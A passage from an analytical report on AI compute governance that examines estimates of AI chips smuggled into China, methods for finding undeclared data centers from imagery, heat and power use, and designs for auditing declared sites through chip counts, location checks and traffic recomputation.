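| Supermicro employees and broker | 141,000 | Half to all | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | None to all | Criminal investigation, no charges announced; blacklisted |
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | 1,776 | Already limited to chips thought to have arrived | Guilty pleas by Hsu and the company |
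| Nine smaller cases | About 28,000 | Varies | Criminal charges and press reports |

Hao Global is the only entry whose quantity comes from a plea agreement, and it makes up less than 1% of the total.

### The detection rate

To estimate all diversion from the known cases, Epoch AI allows for false or exaggerated allegations and then for smuggling that nobody has reported:

*smuggled chips = alleged chips × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate*

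Reporting accuracy is the share of alleged chips that smugglers actually diverted, and the detection rate is the share of actual diversion that has been discovered. Epoch AI's median estimates are 80% for reporting accuracy and 25% for the detection rate. Dividing 0.8 by 0.25 gives a multiplier of 3.2, so each H100e in the list of cases adds about three to the estimate.

At those medians, the full 282,000 H100e would give an estimate of about 900,000, well above Epoch AI's published diversion median of 530,000. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's discounts for individual cases. Taking the midpoint of each range reduces the Supermicro count to about 106,000 H100e and the Megaspeed count to about 55,000. With roughly 30,000 from the other cases, the total falls to 191,000.

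| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total after midpoint discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |

Using midpoints is cruder than Epoch AI's method, which draws many values from each range. An estimate of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25% requires the discounted list to total about 166,000 H100e. Epoch AI's simulation therefore presumably gives Megaspeed less weight than a midpoint does, or discounts the smaller cases too.

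The published 90% interval for diversion runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, very close to the discounted totals at detection rates of 80% and 10%. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore account for nearly the whole interval. Epoch AI gives a 90% range for this rate of 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a footnote. The published lower end fits 80% better, although doubts about individual cases would also lower it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the upper end.

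Epoch AI bases its median on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. The Supermicro indictment, which covers purchases over two years, supports that argument. But tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much evasion they normally miss. Nobody has done the equivalent for buyers of AI chips, so Epoch AI's 25% is an informed guess.

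Using one rate for every case is also questionable when two cases supply most of the total. Large schemes leave more invoices and involve more people, so investigators are probably more likely to find them. If Megaspeed did send all 50,000 chips to China, the formula would add about another 250,000 H100e of undetected smuggling because of that case alone, which may be more than remains to be found. With the other cases kept at the same midpoints, the diversion estimate would fall to about 435,000 H100e if Megaspeed were cleared completely and rise to about 790,000 if the whole allegation were confirmed.

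Some cases come to light years late. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers to China. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, but Epoch AI's list from April 2026 does not include them. At $25,000 per H100e, $300 million of servers would amount to about 12,000 H100e. Multiplying these newly discovered chips by 3.2 would be a mistake, because the discovery raises the detection rate as well as the number of known cases. The chips may be part of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI had already allowed for.

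### Counting sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers there advertise and talk to reporters. In July 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. The next month, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

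Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers (a 90% range), each selling 204 to 12,000 chips (a 95% range). On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips in total. Multiplying the two lower ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1.8 million. The simulation rarely produces such extremes, but the available reporting constrains the estimate only loosely.

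The width of the estimated range depends heavily on how much sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Giving every seller the same volume in each simulation would make the range unrealistically wide, while treating their volumes as unrelated would make it too narrow, because some sellers' good years would cancel out others' bad years. Epoch AI assumes that some variation affects the whole market and some is particular to each seller.

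For 2025 it widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reports gave a number. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US was also restricting the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in those months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e.

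Some buyers arrange their own imports without these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% range from 57% to 96%, and scales up the total to include the rest. The resulting estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The calculation could overstate the total if dealers sell to one another, because the same chip would be counted in both dealers' volumes. Reporters may also have found the larger dealers more easily, which would make the assumed volume per seller too high. The 82% is hard to check, because a company that smuggles chips only for its own use has no reason to advertise.

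### Combining the two routes

The combined median of 660,000 is surprisingly high. A simple average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would be only 615,000, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower one, for diversion, because the diversion cases include specific quantities. The combined median is higher because Epoch AI averages the individual simulation results, not the medians. Both sets of results include a few very large values, which raise many of the averages and therefore their median.

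Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either route because an average is very low only if both results are low. The narrowing is reasonable if the errors in the two routes are unrelated, but that is only partly true here. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's resale evidence, and many of the servers that the *Financial Times* saw on sale were Supermicro's, so some may be the same machines as in the indictment. If Epoch AI had picked a result from one of the two routes at random, the lower end would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 and the upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. That wider interval seems to describe the evidence more fairly.

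Epoch AI's own combined model casts doubt on its remark that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e. The model gives about a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 290,000. The diversion estimate alone implies about a one-in-five chance that it is below 300,000, assuming a roughly lognormal distribution.

### Rival estimates and their shared evidence

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) drew on press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings around 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of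 about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But dealers can advertise chips they do not have, and CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, whose count of China's total compute appears in the previous section, then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the median estimates as follows:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
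| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for the two years is about 23% higher than the earlier work in chips and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved faster chips. It estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83% of the 2024 total, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, and that Blackwells made up roughly half of the 2025 total. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report both support a large Blackwell share.

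The three estimates rely on the same small group of press investigations, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its seller numbers for that year and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from the CNAS model. Epoch AI's main addition is its list of diversion cases, particularly Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI's chip-ownership data cannot serve as a check on the estimates, because Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to that data on April 30, 2026, the day after the study came out.

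Trade records offer a more independent test. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers, it would equal about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 each, or about 180,000 at the price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro entry. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as servers without AI chips or goods in transit that the two countries record differently. Some of the servers may also be part of cases already on Epoch AI's list.

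Still, Malaysia is only one route. If most of that gap consists of AI servers, a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's diversion range would mean that little smuggling went through other routes. The trade figures are much less useful for testing the top of the range, because servers that smugglers declared as something else, or did not declare, would be missing from both countries' records.

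## Finding undeclared data centers from images, heat and power use

Smuggled chips drop out of sales and trade records, but they have to run somewhere to be useful. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Analysts can therefore look for the cooling equipment, heat or electricity use of an undeclared data center, meaning one that its owner has not reported to an overseer. All three signals are weaker at smaller sites, and many things besides AI chips produce them.

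### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for estimating the number of chips at a site from an image. The method focuses on cooling because outsiders often have little information about a site's power use, and cooling is a good clue to it, as Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch then estimates the amount of compute from the power use.

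The analyst first checks that the building is a data center. Epoch AI looks for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, backup generators in rows along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that images at 50 centimetres per pixel show most of these features. Counting the fans on each cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres per pixel.

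Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of its fans, their diameter and the unit's footprint, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two further steps lead to the chips:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server and network overhead)*

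IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. For many chips, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to account for server and network overhead. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 MW of IT power would run about 57,000 such chips.

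At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW using standard conversions. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 GPUs.

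Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. The model's results were 77% to 118% of less direct reference values, such as power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI had used those same values to adjust the model, so errors at a new site could well be larger. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be as low as half the estimate or as high as double, though Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4.

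Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can produce much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's survey, so this is not an independent check. Comparing substations gave the author a closer estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and another looked about the same size. The utility later said it expected to supply an additional 150 MW, but no such announcement would exist for an undeclared site.

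Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds further error. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100e and 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 790 H100e per megawatt, while xAI's Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner has been buying. If the owner is unknown or the chips were smuggled, the analyst has to guess.

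### Mapping known sites and discovering unknown ones

As of *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI's survey covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, which has raised its share of world capacity from 15% to 46%.

The share is weak evidence of how easily analysts would find a site that its owner wanted to hide, because Epoch AI finds most of its candidates in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then uses images to locate and measure them. For example, the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once its analysts knew the sites were in Madison County, they searched images of the area, spotted a large patch of cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts occasionally find new sites in the images.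 While searching for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across neighbouring ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". In its study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have belonged to almost any construction project. After the owner, Khazna, announced the project that October, images were very informative about its progress. In April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August.

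If an overseer suspects a site only after it is built, analysts can go back to archived images of its construction. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and images of the foundations may show where the rows of equipment would go.

Permits are another source, because backup diesel generators usually need an air quality permit that lists their number and capacity. But whether permits are published varies by country and even by local government. The United States has no public queue of data center projects, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, and developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as they can. Ordinary commercial secrecy can therefore look much like an attempt to hide a data center from oversight.

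A confirmed data center may contain no AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI sites from others. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tried to identify AI sites with a statistical model trained on public information about each facility. The training data included confirmed AI sites but no reliable examples of non-AI sites, since a site that discloses no AI hardware may still have some. The paper therefore uses its model to pick out likely candidates, which an overseer would then have to investigate.

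### How the signal fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an overseer could detect at sites of four sizes, assuming about 1 kW per H100e. The figures below for the largest size are scaled up from their description of a 10,000 H100e site.

| Size (H100e) | Continuous power | Typical cooling | What else resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling equipment | The largest cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants |
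| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centers, smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

Sites with fewer chips give off proportionally less heat and use different kinds of cooling equipment. Large cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e is big enough to use them, but it fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small seldom have such towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e has no towers, only chillers that look like a hotel's. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and uses the kind of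 air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Only 3% of small buildings have a cooling tower, but that is still 30,000 in every million. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that data center towers stand in tall arrays on the ground, while most commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof. This difference should rule out many false candidates, though they do not estimate how many would remain. Some large data centers are also hard to identify by their cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power.

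The main test of these limits is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites were above 10 MW or how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centers. Without the second number, nobody can tell how useful the classifier would be in a search, because a program that labelled every building a data center would also find every site above 10 MW.

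Four misses prove little about how often the classifier finds small sites, since one that could find half of them would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. Twenty successes in a row above 10 MW would establish, at 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate for sites that large is at least 86%. Establishing a rate of at least 95% would take 59 in a row. The misses also leave the minimum detectable size uncertain. The largest missed site had 3.2 MW, so the classifier might begin to work at 4 MW or at 9 MW.

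Any such detection limit is a limit on power, and newer chips deliver more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold 23,000 H100e, and a site with 10,000 would draw 4.4 MW. If a treaty fixed its threshold in H100e, sites at that threshold would gradually come to draw too little power to be found, even if the satellites and the classifier stayed as good as they are.

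Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. With deliberate concealment, they think an overseer cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Even the smallest site in that range could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. They also describe the effects of concealment as highly uncertain. Clymer's results do not show how well concealment works, because they come from data centers whose locations were already known.

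### Heat and electricity

Heat can show whether a site is running, whereas cooling equipment shows only what it could run. Scher and Thiergart rate infrared satellites as usable for this purpose within a year, and suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a Texas data center that showed its cooling systems and substations operating. The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin machines also run around the clock and turn their electricity into heat, so an overseer could not have told from the image whether the building held AI chips.

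Thermal images can correct an estimate based on cooling units alone. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building in Vineland with a reported startup date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but all were cold, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. An analyst with only a daylight photograph might have counted tens of thousands of working H100e. SynMax and SatVu both sell thermal surveys, and a few examples selected to show the method working do not give an error rate.

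Electricity records can also help find data centers if the utility cooperates. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data center's consumption stays high and fairly flat. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, chip factories and declared data centers can have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, which suggests that a government can find large loads in its own country. A 100 kW data center would be harder to find because it is one of millions of customers.

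More detailed measurements might distinguish AI from other steady loads. Chips that train a model together tend to compute and exchange results in step, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looked for synchronised changes in the measurements that grid operators collect. The method detected 52.0% of the 102 periods that contained such changes and had a false alarm rate of 20.8%. Those rates apply to short periods, and repeated observation could improve on them.

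*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how much repeated testing helps detection. It sets the false-alarm rate for each five-minute window at 1%. For some training runs, the test flagged only 1% to 7% of windows. A day has 288 windows, so a site without training would produce about 3 alarms a day, while a run flagged in 4% of windows would produce about 12. The paper's method for combining windows kept false alarms close to its target of 0.1% over a day, at 0.15% in 2,000 runs without a signal. The hardest cases would take longer to detect. The methods in both papers need detailed measurements from a known building or part of the grid, so they would be more useful for checking suspected sites than for finding unknown ones.

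### What an alarm is worth

Hidden data centers are rare, and even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent buildings. Suppose that a country has 10,000 candidate buildings, of which 5 are hidden data centers. A test detects 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

*real sites flagged = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5*

*innocent buildings flagged = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

The test flags about 104 buildings, of which 4 or 5 are undeclared data centers, so any given alarm has about a 4% chance of being correct.

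Inspectors who visited two buildings a week would need a year to get through the list, and about a hundred of their visits would find a factory, a hospital or perhaps a military site whose owner had good reasons to keep foreigners out. A country's refusal to open one flagged building would be weak evidence of cheating unless other evidence pointed to the same site. The politics may be harder than the logistics. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site since 1997, but no member demanded one in the first 25 years.

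Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. Perfect detection would add half a site to the expected number found and leave the hundred false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would shorten the list of flagged buildings to about 15. The size of the starting list matters just as much, because searching a million buildings at a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

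One way to shorten the list is to apply a second test to the flagged buildings. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 5 buildings would remain, 4 of them real hidden sites. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with power records, which they describe as independent. The two are only partly independent, because both tests could easily flag a bitcoin mine, which has large cooling equipment and a steady load. Adding the second test also raises the chance of missing each hidden site to 19%.

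The 90% in this example is generous for deliberately hidden sites. Inspectors could not measure it directly, because after finding four sites they would not know whether there was a fifth.

### Informants, suppliers and intelligence agencies

Information about a particular place can make the same images much more convincing. Suppose an informant's report raises the chance that a building is a hidden data center from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. If the test above then flags that building, the chance rises to about 91%. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellite images and public reports to be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites.

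Nuclear inspection provides some evidence that this combination works. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the American, British and French governments used intelligence to disclose a second one at Fordow. Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, United Nations inspectors followed up tips from Western governments and did not find the revived weapons programmes those governments alleged. The Federation of American Scientists takes the fact that the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own team of satellite image analysts as a sign that images are effective. The team's existence shows that inspectors find images useful, but not how often images alone have led to an undeclared site. Enrichment plants are also much rarer than data centers, so a tip about an unexplained industrial building is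 easier to interpret in nuclear inspection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists whistleblowing among the mechanisms that could serve many kinds of AI agreement. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, five include protections for whistleblowers and six include satellite surveillance. The value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a site. If, for illustration, each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 staff would almost certainly be reported, while one with 50 would have about a 40% chance. Staff whom a government has selected for their loyalty would be less likely to talk, and they might all keep quiet for the same reasons.

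Baker and colleagues note that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' records could help reveal hidden sites. Suppliers may know of a site without knowing its purpose. Their records would be most useful for large sites, which need equipment that few other customers buy. However, a government hiding a site might require domestic suppliers to keep their records secret, and it could also control the utility. Baker and colleagues expect well-hidden sites with strong security to be hard to detect with their methods.

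There is little public evidence of what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all these sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article the CIA published, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and greatly increase the amount of false information, so human sources will matter more. The article is a forecast and does not discuss data centers.

In the most optimistic estimate, which assumes that governments cooperate, the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* attributes this figure to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, although *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. The estimate relies heavily on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which satellites cannot replace. If the total stock were 20 million H100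 equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each.

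## Auditing declared data centers: designs and prototype tests

Once an overseer knows where a data center is, an inspector must still check that it contains the declared chips and that they do only the declared work. Checking the work requires evidence the operator cannot falsify, but the operator wants to keep its models, code and customers' data from a possible rival.

Baker and colleagues divide the second problem into two parts. The inspector must confirm that each declared job was what the operator claimed, and that the site had no computing time left for undeclared jobs. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm both without the others.

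| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Relies on suppliers that one side may not trust |
| 2. Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure total activity | Operators might disguise one kind of work as another |
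| 4. Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| 5. Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can rarely check the findings |

Some of the layers share weak points, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". Network taps and analog sensors both need a trusted cluster, a small set of secured computers that analyse the evidence or rerun samples of the declared work. Anyone who corrupted that cluster could undermine both layers. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same staff. The on-chip features have the least in common with the rest, because their reliability depends mainly on how the chips were designed and made. If six unrelated layers each had a 50% chance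 of exposing a violation, together they would miss it less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three.

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

### Counting the chips

Taps and sensors are of limited use at a site whose chips nobody has counted, but the six layers do not include a physical inventory. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start one immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed.

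Counting servers would not expose replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case, so inspectors would need to have the servers perform a task that a replica could not. They could test a random sample of chips. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing or fake, testing 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

An inspection's result is valid only for the day of the visit. Cameras and tamper-evident seals can extend that period, but Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for audits between rival states, advises against relying on seals alone. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee protection against tampering by a capable state, and proposes watching the site continuously, perhaps with guards of different backgrounds. Monitors would track who enters, which devices they touch and what crosses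 the perimeter.

An inventory does not require access to models or data, although the count itself may be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. A complete, accurate inventory would still not show how the chips were being used.

### Checking location by signal delay

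Between visits, an overseer could check roughly where each chip is by timing its replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is within 150 km of the landmark. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 17 milliseconds cannot be in Hong Kong. Slow networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why some experts prefer this method to satellite positioning, whose signals are easier to fake and often cannot get through a data center's walls.

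Location checks based on network delays can be coarse. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) checked the delays from 169 measuring stations to a cloud machine against its true location and 11 decoys around the world. The delays fitted the true location and ruled out nine decoys, but the other two would also have passed. One station reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong. The method discards such readings by looking for the location that fits most stations' readings.

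Other systems are closer to commercial use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional Nvidia software that can show which country a chip is in. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Even $12.5 million is less than a dollar for each H100e Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

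The method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. A chip still in its crate and a diverted chip kept offline would both fail to respond, so an overseer would need a rule for how long a chip may go without responding.

Location checks also depend on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. At a site with 100,000 chips, wrongly rejecting even one in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests protecting the key with stronger physical barriers.

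According to the same report, location checks would reveal little unless a landmark is very close to the chip. A chip could even measure its own position and disclose only that it was in a permitted area. Nvidia objects to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill to require location checks, replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. This addresses the worry about kill switches better than the worry about security, because any added software that uses the chip's key could itself have flaws.

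### Traffic records and recomputation

An inspector could establish what the chips are doing by keeping a record of the data that enters and leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for every link between a data center and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data change, and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data.

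Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed facility on the site, where computers rerun the work. If the operator declared that a piece of text was an approved model's answer to a customer, rerunning that model on the same request should produce the same text. The operator fails the test if the data are missing or do not match the hash.

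The inspector can rerun a very small share of the records and still catch large-scale cheating:

*detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Here *p* is the share of records checked and *k* is the number of false ones. Checking 0.1% of records gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 3,000 false ones, and checking 1% gives the same chance when there are 300. The formula holds only if the operator cannot predict which records the inspector will choose and every false record fails when rerun. If only half failed, an operator facing 0.1% checks could submit about 6,000 false records at the same risk.

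Whether 3,000 false records matter depends on how much data each can hide. If each could carry 10 kilobytes of undeclared data, together they would carry 30 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a large model. Exporting a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 100 million false records, and the inspector would almost certainly catch at least one. But 30 megabytes is more than enough for the results of a secret experiment or a description of a better training method.

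Rerunning an honest record must also reproduce its output. AI chips perform many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in how they do so can change the output. If 0.1% of honest records failed for this reason, an inspector who reran 1,000 a day would get about one false alarm a day, and a cheating operator could blame its failed checks on the same cause. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software can reproduce results bit for bit if the inspector knows certain details of the original run. Cankaya still expects some unexplained mismatches and wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate them.

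Even perfect matches would not prove that nothing else ran on the chips. The design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables, but it does not directly prevent the work. It depends on guards and physical searches because someone could carry the results out of the building. It is intended mainly for sites that answer customers' requests. Recording a training run would require either a much larger monitored area or taps on the fast links between chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved engineering problems with such taps, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying.

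The two sides do not have to trust each other's processors. A glass splitter copies the outgoing hashes to the operator, who can recompute them to check that the inspector receives nothing else. Inside the sealed facility, at least three sets of computers from different suppliers process the same data, including one set trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. No result leaves until the computers have compared their answers. Cankaya adopted this arrangement because decades of work on nuclear arms control have not produced an accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Using several sets of computers is a reasonable response to that problem, provided that they do not all have the same flaw.

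Secrecy is harder to guarantee. The sealed facility handles model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the facility might occupy only three server racks, so the operator could guard it much more closely than a whole data center. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could replace the facility. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until the technique matures.

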